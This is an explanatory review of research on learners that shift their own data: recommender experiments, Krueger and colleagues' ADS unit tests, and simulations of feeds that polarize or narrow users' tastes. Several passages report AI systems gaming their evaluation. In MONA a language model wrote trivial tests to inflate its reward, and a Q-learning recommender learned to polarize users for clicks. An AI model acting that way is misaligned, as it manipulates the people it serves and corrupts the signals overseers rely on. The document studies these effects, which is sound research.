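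This is good evidence that a deployed system's outputs can change later feedback, but it is less clear what changed. Google tracked browser cookies, so the researchers considered whether the apparent learning came only from a bias in which cookies lasted. They thought this unlikely, partly because ad quality predicted the effects and had no obvious reason to predict a cookie bias. That seems right if people clear their cookies at random. But if poor ads drive away the people most willing to click on ads, ad quality would predict a bias in which cookies last. Even if nobody left, users may have learned that Google's ads tend to be bad without any change in which products they want.

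Random assignment has a different weakness when only a small share of users gets the new system, because the old system still supplies most of the training data and creators still make content to suit it. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a thumbnail redesign that had no significant effect on key metrics in tests before launch but a positive effect afterwards. They suggest that creators adapted their images and that the recommender then amplified whatever did well. A small test that finds no change in users is therefore only weak evidence about a full launch. Training each version only on its own group's data would help, but they note that it can be prohibitively expensive.

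### Dropout within experiments

Dropout can change the mix of users even in a randomized experiment. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to a partisan feed and 100 to an ordinary one, with 50 moderates and 50 partisans in each group. If 30 moderates quit the partisan feed and nobody quits the other, the people who finish click on 63% of partisan stories in the partisan-feed group and 50% in the ordinary-feed group. The experiment would appear to show a 13-point effect even if the feed changed nobody.

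Equal dropout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If 30 partisans also quit the ordinary feed, each group has lost 30 people, but the gap grows to 26 points. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra reviewed how field experiments check for this problem in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments* (2022). They found no consensus on method and showed that the most common test doesn't, in general, establish whether the comparison is valid.

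One remedy is to calculate how much dropout could have skewed the result. Suppose 90 of 100 people in the treated group answer the final survey and 54 of them (60%) agree with a statement, while in the control group 80 of 100 answer and 40 (50%) agree. The treated group has 10 extra respondents. If all 10 agreed, removing them leaves 44 out of 80, or 55%. If none did, it leaves 54 out of 80, or 67.5%. The effect is then between 5 and 17.5 percentage points, before allowing for sampling error. These limits are called Lee bounds, and they assume that the treatment never makes anyone less likely to respond. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* uses them to deal with dropout.

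### When the distinction matters

Losing 30 moderates raises a feed's average click rate by the same 13 points as changing the tastes of all 50, so developers who judge the feed by that rate will score the two outcomes equally. Prediction accuracy has the same problem. Krueger and colleagues note that a recommender can also raise it by driving away the users who are hardest to predict.

This equivalence depends on how the feed is scored. If each of the original 100 users sees one partisan story, the feed gets 50 clicks. It gets only 44 after the departures, but about 63 if everyone stays and the moderates change. A feed scored on total clicks therefore scores lower if it drives moderates away and higher if it changes them, much like a recommender trained for retention.

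Someone who quits a feed loses a service but keeps their tastes and judgment. Someone whose tastes have changed may be glad of it, or may have become a person they would once have been horrified to be. To correct for departures, a developer can survey people who left or give more weight to the remaining moderates. But reweighting won't recover the earlier judgment of people who have changed, and restoring the old feed may not either.

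These questions help in reading any study that reports changed users:

- Did the researchers follow the same people?
- How many people dropped out of each group, and how did they differ from those who stayed?
- Was there a comparison group over the same period, and did the researchers assign people to it at random?
- When the researchers measured tastes, did everyone choose from the same items?
- Could people have been answering or clicking to influence what they would see next?
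- Did the researchers measure beliefs, and did they test for the taste before exposure?
- Did the difference last once everyone had the same feed again?

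## Experiments in which learners shifted their own data

Researchers who simulate a recommender's users can look up every user's tastes at any moment, so they don't have to infer from clicks whose tastes have changed and who has left. Krueger and colleagues used simulations to study which training methods lead a learner to change its own future data. They first presented the idea in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, and expanded it in their 2020 paper on ADS.

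Krueger and colleagues built two very small "unit tests" and a toy news site. In each unit test, a learner can improve its later results by doing worse now. A learner meant to be myopic passes only if it ignores this opportunity. They kept the tests simple so that any learner with a revealed incentive could act on it.

### A wrong guess that makes the next one easier

In the first test, the learner repeatedly guesses two numbers. The second number is random, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first also has a mean of 0, but its variance is 0 if the learner's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5, and $\sigma^2$ otherwise. The penalty is the squared error, so guessing 0 for both numbers always minimizes the expected penalty on the current step.

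Over many steps, a different strategy can have a lower average penalty. A learner that always guesses 0 for both numbers has an average penalty of $\sigma^2 + 1$. A learner that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number has an average penalty of about 1.25 for that number and none for the first, which is now always 0. The deliberately wrong guess gives a lower total whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25. The learner has made the first number trivial to predict without getting any better at prediction, much as a recommender could make its users more predictable.

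### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

The second test uses reinforcement learning. At each step the learner either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did the step before:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last time, cooperating lowers its current reward by 1/2 compared with defecting and raises its next reward by 1. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile for a learner with a discount factor above 0.5. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −1/2.

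Cooperation, usually considered the good outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, counts as failure here, because a myopic learner should have no reason to give up reward now for a better environment later. Krueger and colleagues made the learner myopic by setting the discount factor to 0, and trained it with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes an action more likely when a good reward follows it.

The ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. They passed less often when Krueger and colleagues added an outer loop, a second layer of training that adjusts or selects the learners.

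### How selection brings the incentive back

Their main outer loop was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed to tune settings such as the learning rate while training is under way. In the version that Krueger and colleagues used, it works like this:

1. Many learners train in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
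2. The outer loop scores each learner.
3. It replaces the lowest-scoring 20% with copies of the highest-scoring 20%, including everything the copied learners have learned.
4. It randomly changes the learners' settings, and training resumes.

The score can differ from the quantity that the inner training optimizes. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as an advantage, because developers can select directly for the results they care about. In the unit tests, the score was the reward, or the negative of the error, on the last step of the interval.

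The inner training pushes every learner toward defecting, since defecting gives a higher reward on each step. But the outer loop compares whole learners and copies the ones that score better. A learner that usually cooperates has probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to score 0, while one that usually defects tends to score −1/2. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, which requires no foresight from any learner.

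Krueger and colleagues suggest two ways that an outer loop can reveal the incentive. It may evaluate learners over a longer period than the inner training does, or it may pick up the correlation between a learner's current action and its previous one. The longer period can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step.

They illustrate the one-step case with five learners that always cooperate and earn 0 each. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. The copy also earns 1/2 on its first defection because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. The original defector, however, drops to −1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts turning defectors back into cooperators.

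Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. This supports the time-scale explanation and means the problem isn't limited to population-based training.

### Population size and interval

Larger populations and shorter intervals made failure more common. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to act before the inner training pulls learners back toward defecting. Larger populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. The learners in the second test start with random tendencies. With the distribution that Krueger and colleagues used, the most cooperative of 10 learners would typically start out cooperating about 82% of the time, and the most cooperative of 1,000 about 96% of the time.

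A company that tests several versions of a feed on live users and keeps the one with the most engagement is manually running something like a slow outer loop. If one version gains engagement by changing its users, the company may select it without knowing why it did well. But comparing a handful of versions over a month means a small population and a long interval, and the unit tests produced the fewest failures under those conditions.

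### A myopic learner that failed without an outer loop

Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. With a discount factor of 0, it should be completely myopic. If the learner had cooperated and defected equally often on previous steps, its average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would learn to defect.

The Q-learner that Krueger and colleagues tested didn't get an even mixture, though, because it picked a random action 10% of the time and otherwise chose whichever action had the higher estimated value. Its data therefore consisted mostly of cooperation following cooperation, which earns 0, and defection following defection, which earns −1/2. From that data, cooperating can look at least as good as defecting. When the estimate for defecting is higher, the learner defects several times in a row, its rewards drop, and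 the estimate falls again.

In the first 5 runs, 3 learners kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, including those 5, 10 failed in this way, and the behavior persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. But they had given the learner an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without a setup of this kind, it always learned to defect. These runs show that setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but they don't suggest that Q-learning commonly fails in this way.

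### The toy news site

The unit tests contain no users, so Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, to model how a system might shape its evaluators. At each step, one user visits, the recommender chooses an article type for the top position, and the user clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the user's click.

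Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often users of that type visit:

$$P(x \text{ visits}) = \frac{e^{g_x}}{\sum_k e^{g_k}}$$

It also has an interest $W_{x,a}$ in each article type $a$. When the recommender puts $a$ in the top position for a user of type $x$, both change:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,a}, \qquad W_{x,a} \leftarrow W_{x,a} + 0.003$$

The simulation then rescales that type's 10 interests to form a vector of length 1, so a rise in one interest shrinks the others.

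The loyalty rule changes the mix of users, since people who like the top article come back more often and people who dislike it come back less. The interest rule changes what individual users are interested in, to model how seeing a fake news story may make people more interested in similar ones.

Small advantages in loyalty build on themselves. If all 10 types start equal, each accounts for 10% of visits. If one type's loyalty rises by 1 and the others don't change, its share grows to about 23%, and the extra visits give it more chances to become even more loyal. After a few hundred steps, a single type usually made up almost the entire audience.

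Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 matched trials without it. Each trial had 20 learners. Each learner had its own copy of the site, and all the copies started with the same users. Every 10 steps, the outer loop copied the learners that predicted clicks most accurately, but it didn't adjust their settings.

They measured selection of users by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original mix of user types and the current one. It is 0 if the mix hasn't changed, and about 2.3 if only one of 10 equally common types remains. They measured within-user change by the cosine distance between each type's original interests and its current ones, which is 0 if the balance of interests is the same and grows with the angle between the two vectors.

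Accuracy and both kinds of shift rose faster with the outer loop, and users' interests ended up further from where they began. The two sets of trials had the same users and the same measure of success, so the extra shift came from how the outer loop selected recommenders.

### The 60% threshold

A better recommender will cause some extra shift on this site even if it gains nothing from doing so, because it shows people more of what they like, which makes them more loyal. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Learners with the outer loop caused less shift than those without it when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above. The researchers think only relatively strong learners can detect the incentive that the outer loop reveals, which is relevant to predicting how more capable systems will behave.

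That explanation is plausible, but the shift itself contributes to accuracy on this site. An audience with one type of user is easier to predict than one with ten, so some learners may have passed 60% because their users had already changed. Comparing learners at equal accuracy can't fully separate skill from the effect of an easier audience.

The published equations turn interests into click probabilities with the same formula that turns loyalties into visits. With 10 interests rescaled to length 1, no article type could then get more than about 24% of a user's clicks, and no recommender could predict clicks with 60% accuracy for long, so the simulation probably scaled up the interests at some point. The exact threshold therefore deserves less weight than the pattern that stronger learners caused more shift.

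The pattern appeared only when user types were about equally common at the start and loyalty changed faster than interests. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that interests must change smoothly because a change in interests makes the learner's old predictions wrong, while a change in the mix of users only requires it to predict accurately for different people.

They also emphasize that they built the shift into the site. Seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, so nobody gets bored or reacts against what they see, and all users of a type change together. The experiment doesn't measure how much real people change, but it shows that if people responded in this way, adding selection could make a recommender change them faster and further.

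### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's evaluations, no learner returns to the same copy within that interval.

With context swapping, a learner that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma still loses 1/2 in reward, but the extra reward of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. Because the outer loop copies learners that do better than the others, cooperating helps a learner's rivals get copied. Context swapping brought failures close to the ordinary learners' level in both unit tests, although with 10 learners and an interval of 1, up to 20% of behavior was still cooperative. It also kept Q-learners from ever settling into mostly cooperating.

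On the news site, rotating learners among copies of the site made no significant difference to the shift caused by learners with the outer loop. Without the outer loop, it seemed mainly to hamper learning. There were 20 learners and an interval of 10, so the rotation was long enough. Krueger and colleagues attribute the result to the copies diverging. Each copy starts with the same users, but after a while one audience may like politics and another sport. The best recommendations then differ from copy to copy, and a learner keeps encountering users it hasn't learned to predict.

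Another likely reason is that context swapping only stops a learner from benefiting later from the shifts it causes. A recommender that shows people what they already like still makes them more loyal as a by-product, whichever recommender they see next.

The method would also be hard to use on real platforms because it assumes that the copies don't influence one another. A platform's users talk and share posts, so a company couldn't easily divide them into isolated groups.

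### Later tests with language models

The term ADS has since spread beyond recommenders. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists it among the causes of misalignment and warns that the shift can grow as developers retrain a model on preferences it has already altered. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) analyzes mathematically how fast a learner can shift its own data before standard statistical guarantees no longer hold.

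*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a post from the team behind the original tests, proposes using the prisoner's dilemma on language models but reports no results. The test evaluates training methods, and a language model has already been trained. Someone could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. The post instead recommends fine-tuning the model on the game with myopic reinforcement learning and treating cooperation as a serious warning sign. Even then, a model might cooperate because it was imitating far-sighted people in its training text, or defect because it recognized the test from the published paper.

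*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment in which a language model could shape its own evaluation. The model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to make the code easy to write by choosing correct but overly simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests.

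Their alternative trains the model at each step only on the reward for that step, so writing easy tests brings no credit for the code that passes them later. To keep the model useful over longer tasks, the reward can include an overseer's judgment of how helpful the step will be, made without seeing the outcome. With the rewards for each step unchanged, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. This experiment is a cleaner example of a learner changing how it is judged than the news site, although the evaluator was a set of tests and the researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer.

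Farquhar and colleagues note that their method does not address manipulation within a single step, such as a chatbot telling users what they want to hear. The model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether a step is a good idea. If developers trained many models this way and kept the ones with the highest total reward, the unit tests suggest that selection could bring back the longer-term incentive.

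When a language model is in use, its outputs can change the world and so change its later inputs. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that this loop can lead a model to pursue an objective more strongly and cause harmful side effects, with no further training.

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* that developers had made little use of population-based training for language models. The team trained eight models in parallel and periodically replaced those that lagged well behind with copies of stronger ones. On four benchmarks of reasoning and tool use, the resulting models beat eight trained independently with the same amount of compute. Automatic checks scored the answers, and the replacement step compared models on a fixed set of validation problems.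 No model could therefore improve its score by changing the problems or the judge, as it could if selection used ratings from the models' own users.

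## Simulated recommenders that move or narrow tastes

On Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, seeing an article made any user a little more interested in its topic. Researchers have also simulated other rules for how people react, including one under which tastes never change. These rules matter at least as much as the recommenders, because a recommender can only exploit reactions that are built into its simulated users.

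### Fixed tastes, narrower choices

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose preferences stay fixed throughout. Ten new items appear at each step, and each user picks one item that they haven't had before. Users can judge about 98% of an item's value in advance, but they also favor items near the top of the list. They pick the item with the highest

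$$n^{-0.8} \times P$$

where $n$ is its position in the list and $P$ is how good it looks to them. An item in tenth place has to look about 6.3 times as good as the first item to be chosen, so the order of the list can change what people pick without changing what they like.

The study compared four common kinds of recommender. One recommends whatever is popular, one matches items' attributes to users, one relies on what a user's friends chose, and one uses matrix factorization, which infers tastes from patterns in everybody's choices. A random recommender and an ideal one that knows each item's true value served as comparisons. In one version of the simulation, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps, and then ran for another 50. In the other, they trained after ten steps and again at each of the remaining 90. (The paper also gives the length as 1,000 steps, which doesn't fit either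 schedule.)

Chaney and colleagues measured sameness by pairing each user with the one the recommender rated most similar and calculating the pair's Jaccard index, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. Two people who have each chosen 10 items, 5 of them the same, score 5/15, or one third.

After one round of training, the pairs became slightly more alike than they would have been with ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, all four recommenders made the pairs more alike than they needed to be. The excess grew with each cycle, without a matching gain in value to users. Random pairs also became more alike, most of all under the popularity recommender.

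Retraining makes users' choices more alike because the recommender treats choices from its own lists as evidence of taste. If two similar users both pick the top item, the next version is more likely to show them the same things. The users who lost the most value relative to ideal recommendations were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbor's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may lose more value because the recommender represents their tastes poorly.

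In this simulation, users' behavior therefore becomes more alike while their tastes stay the same. With ideal recommendations, they would immediately choose by their original preferences again.

### Interest that feeds on itself

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let interest itself drift. A user has an interest $\mu$ in each item, which can be any positive or negative number, and clicks on the item with probability

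$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}$$

Each time the user sees the item, their interest rises by a small amount $\delta$ if they click and falls by $\delta$ if they don't.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 and the user starts with an interest of 1. At first they click 73% of the time, so their interest goes up more often than it goes down, which makes the next click more likely. If the recommender simply keeps showing the item, their interest will typically reach 5 after about 490 showings, and they will then click more than 99% of the time. If they had started at −1, their interest would probably have fallen in the same way.

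Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item "degenerate" if it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started, and "strongly degenerate" if it also stays away. They prove that interest becomes strongly degenerate if the recommender keeps showing the item forever, each change in interest is limited in size, and interest tends to rise when it is already high and fall when it is already low. Under these conditions, the recommender can affect only how fast this happens, unless it stops showing the item.

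The conditions are mathematically mild, but they rule out people who get tired of things they see too often. They also don't cover all of the paper's own simulation, which draws $\delta$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01. For about half of the items, $\delta$ is negative, so a click on one of them lowers interest and pulls the user back toward indifference. Jiang and colleagues write that interest in every item goes to an extreme, but their strong theorem supports this only for items with a positive $\delta$.

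The simulation had one user, 100 items and 5,000 steps, with five items shown at each step. The recommenders changed the user's interests at very different speeds, listed here from fastest to slowest:

1. A recommender that knows every $\delta$ and always shows the items with the five highest, which also earns the most clicks in the long run.
2. A recommender that knows the user's current interests and shows the top five.
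3. Thompson sampling, a standard method that learns from clicks while still trying uncertain items.
4. An upper confidence bound method, which explores more and always tries new items first.
5. A random recommender.

Under every simulated recommender except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Random recommendations also moved the user's interests, but much more slowly.

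The second recommender on the list is myopic, yet it changed the user faster than either of the learning methods. Adding a little noise to its knowledge sped up the drift, because the errors sometimes turned up items whose appeal grew faster. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

As a remedy, Jiang and colleagues favor continuing to explore and add new items, so that no item has to appear forever. When the catalog grew at a steady rate, the random recommender and the two learning methods stopped pushing interests further, but the two recommenders with perfect knowledge did not.

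The model treats every item as separate, so coming to like one football video has no effect on the user's interest in another. It also has only one user. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that having only one user conflicts with the way many recommenders work, since they predict one person's tastes from other people's.

### A recommender that learned to polarize

The researchers gave the fastest recommender in that simulation every $\delta$, so it didn't learn how to change people. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard learner would discover an opportunity to change people by itself, using a simulation that assigns numbers to their causal diagram of user tampering.

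The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user is modeled as three click probabilities, one per source. The "strong left" user starts at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for each of the others. The "moderate left" user starts at 30% for left-wing, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing posts. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user clicks on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the rest.

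In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 75%. Right-wing users react the same way to left-wing posts, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made people more polarized, and they say their version greatly simplifies it.

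The learner used Q-learning, this time with a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. Its input included the number of posts shown and clicked from each source, but not the user's politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans used the basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep version that large platforms would need might have reached a harmless policy by chance.

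With left-wing users, the learned policy went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist posts, and the user's clicks revealed which way they leaned.
2. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, even though these got few clicks.
3. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click.

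The recommender showed right-wing users the same pattern with left and right reversed, and it showed the centrist mostly what they already liked. The same phases appeared with four users who weren't in its training.

It's easy to see why this pays. Suppose the recommender already knows that it is dealing with the strong left user. Opening with a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one costs 0.3 expected clicks. If $p$ is the average polarization factor, that post also raises the chance of a click on each of the 29 remaining left-wing posts by $0.4(p-1)$. Ignoring the slight discount, the right-wing post is worth showing if

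$$29 \times 0.4\,(p-1) > 0.3$$

which means that $p$ has to be above about 1.026. Under these rules, a post that makes someone just 3% more likely to click on their own side's content is worth showing even though they'll probably ignore it.

The result fits Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited tampering well, because without the polarization rule there would be no reason to show a known left-winger a run of right-wing posts. The recommender also wasn't just pushing everyone toward an extreme, since it left the centrist alone, who was the only user it had no means of polarizing.

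Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned similar rewards. They conclude that policies without tampering can do about as well, and find it worrying that the learner converged on tampering anyway. But the alternative also polarizes people by accident, because about a third of its ten random posts come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore suggests that deliberate polarization gained little over accidental polarization, but it doesn't show that leaving users' views alone would have earned as much.

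### Measuring shifts against a baseline

Russell, who had claimed that recommenders make people more predictable, later worked with Micah Carroll and two others on a way to estimate such effects before a platform deploys a new recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, they represent a person's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and the item the person chooses as a vector $x_t$. The item's value to that person is the dot product $u_t^\top x_t$. In their simulation both vectors are directions on a circle, so an item is worth 1 to someone whose preferences point the same way, 0 if they point at a right angle to it, and −1 if they point the opposite way. Slides for a talk on the paper give sensationalized news and dry journalism as an example of two such directions.

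The simulated users start with preferences around 130°. At each step they choose something from the feed. Their preferences then tend to shift toward ones that would make them happier with the feed they expect, which they judge by what is most common in the current feed. Users with preferences near 270° choose most consistently, so a feed can get the most engagement from them. The design therefore includes the incentive Russell described to make people predictable.

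Real platforms can't observe users' preferences, so the team tried to infer them from records of what the feed showed and what users picked. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network estimates a user's next preferences, a fixed formula turns the estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network when the prediction is wrong. Its estimates were almost as good as those from an exact calculation that was given the true rules for how preferences change. This improves on simulations that specify those rules by hand, because the same method could run on real logs. But the researchers still have to supply the formula that links preferences to choices, and different preferences can sometimes lead to the same predicted choices.

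An estimate of how far people will move doesn't say whether the move is bad. The team therefore defined "safe shifts", changes that they were willing to trust, and measured how far a recommender departs from them. They used two baselines. One keeps people's initial preferences, and the other lets preferences develop as they would under a random recommender, as a stand-in for having no recommender at all. The distance from a baseline is

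$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^\top u_t^{\pi} - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $u_t^{\pi}$ is the person's preferences under the recommender $\pi$, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is their preferences under the baseline, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over chance. In words, it is how much more people value their choices than they would have if their preferences had followed the baseline. Suppose the recommender moves someone from 130° to 270°, where they choose an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 to them now but −0.77 to the person they were at the start, so this choice adds 1.77 to the distance from their initial preferences.

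The team then scored each recommender's results by the preferences people actually developed and by both baselines:

| Recommender | Preferences they developed | Initial preferences | Preferences under random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Penalized reinforcement learning | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

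(The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.)

The reinforcement learning recommender moved users' preferences to a single point far from where they started. The myopic recommender moved them in the same direction, but less. Users of the reinforcement learning system valued their choices the most, but those choices had about zero value under their initial preferences. The reinforcement learning system's summed score was 35% below the myopic recommender's, which was 40% below that of a third system penalized for departing from the two baselines.

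The 40% gap is less impressive than it looks because the penalized system trained on the same three equally weighted scores that make up the sum. The 35% gap is more informative because neither recommender in that comparison trained on the baselines.

The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, leaving it below even the myopic system's. And the measure doesn't separate harmful changes from growth. If a feed introduces someone to jazz, and they come to love music that would have bored them before, the distance rises just as it would if they had come to love conspiracy theories. The team accept that no list of safe shifts will be complete, so their method will penalize some harmless recommenders. They treat a large distance as a reason to investigate further.

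A platform would have to estimate all this from its learned model of users, which makes mistakes. For a recommender trained inside the learned model without the penalty, the estimated summed score was 7.17, while the true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalized system higher, but it overestimated the recommender with the worst true score the most. A platform that set a fixed pass mark could therefore approve the kind of system it wanted to reject.

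### Language models as simulated users

More recent simulations use language models to play the users. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) names RecAgent (2023) as the first such system for recommenders and describes early attempts to simulate narrowing feeds as limited in depth.

*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger simulation, with 4,905 simulated shoppers for office products and 19,412 for toys. A language model wrote each shopper's profile from a real Amazon customer's history. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper picks one of five recommended products, and the recommender then retrains on the choices. The language model updates the profiles every five rounds.

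All four recommenders that the team tested came to concentrate their recommendations on fewer products. The team measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products appear equally often and approaches 1 if a few products get nearly all the exposure. For one conventional recommender, it rose from 0.60 to 0.91 on toys. In most cases, each shopper also saw a narrower range of categories over time. This narrowing was generally slower under the two newer recommenders, which generate a product's code piece by piece instead of scoring every product.

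These figures describe the products the recommenders showed, not the shoppers' tastes. Because every shopper has to pick one of the five products, the lists could narrow without any change in taste, as they did in Chaney and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues also didn't calibrate their shoppers against real behavior, and they ran each configuration only once.

*SimUSER* (2025) comes closer to measuring taste. A recommender showed 50 simulated users only action and horror films, and the researchers had them rate 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. The users tended to rate action and horror higher and very different genres lower, particularly after 20 pages. The researchers interpret this as the exposure effect, in which people come to like what they see often. It could also be role-play. A language model that reads that its character has been through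 dozens of pages of horror films may reasonably infer that the character already liked horror, even though the recommender showed little else.

*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to simulate 20 people watching short videos. The variety of what they watched fell sharply in the first few rounds, and users were generally less satisfied when their feeds were narrower, a reaction resembling boredom. Jiang and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite for items that came to dominate users' feeds. A simulation of 20 users can't establish which is right about people, but it does show that using a language model introduces the model's own assumptions about human reactions, which are harder to inspect than a written rule.

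### One article, five reactions

Suppose a left-leaning reader sees a right-wing article and doesn't click on it. The simulations with written rules disagree about what happens next:

- For Chaney and colleagues, the reader's tastes stay the same.
- For Jiang and colleagues, the reader becomes less interested in that kind of article, provided that $\delta$ is positive.
- On Krueger and colleagues' news site, the reader becomes slightly more interested in it.
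- For Kasirzadeh and Evans, the reader becomes keener on left-wing articles.
- In the simulation by Carroll, Russell and their coauthors, a feed full of such articles leads the reader to expect more of them, and makes it more likely that the reader's preferences will move toward them.

These rules can't all be true of the same reader, and choosing a different one can reverse a result. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had used the news site's rule, right-wing posts would have made left-wing users more interested in right-wing posts, so the recommender could not have used them to increase those users' interest in left-wing ones. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) argues more generally that modeling choices critically shape what simulations find.

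The simulations show that a fairly ordinary learner, rewarded only for engagement, can discover and use a way to change simulated users without being told how they change. They can't show that real people change in these ways. The safe-shift paper acknowledges that its setup was chosen so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will be like this.

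Simulations can also indicate how large an effect to look for in experiments on people. With 300 recommendations instead of 30 and a lasting effect, showing the polarizing post would benefit the recommender if it made the strong left user 0.25% more likely to click on their own side's content. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in an experiment with a few hundred participants.

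## Experiments on ratings, tastes and viewing

Many recommenders show people a predicted rating for a movie or product and later ask for their own rating. If the prediction influences the answer, the system is altering the evaluations it learns from. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Is seeing believing?* by asking users to re-rate movies. People gave much the same ratings as before when they saw no prediction. When the researchers showed them a prediction deliberately set one point above or below their original rating, the new rating tended to move in that direction.

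These users were recalling movies they had seen some time earlier, so the displayed number may have filled in for a faded memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, removed this possibility by having people rate things they had just experienced for the first time. They were testing for anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls a person's judgment toward it. Their 2011 workshop paper, in the proceedings *Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl, 2011), describes the three experiments in detail.

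### How far a displayed prediction moves a rating

In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Most of them saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5, supposedly from a recommender. Their average ratings were:

| When the prediction appeared | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
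| After the episode, before rating | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system "in its early stages of development" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22. The 0.70 gap in the first row is about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect.

The second row is the best evidence on whether the prediction changed people's enjoyment or only the number they reported. A prediction shown after the episode couldn't have affected people's enjoyment of it, yet it moved ratings about as much as one shown before. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that anchoring probably happens while people decide on their answer. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest extra effect on enjoyment.

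The third row suggests that people give less weight to a system they have reason to distrust, since the gap of 0.25 is too small to distinguish from zero. But that gap is not reliably smaller than the gap of 0.70, because the difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, based on the published averages and standard deviations.

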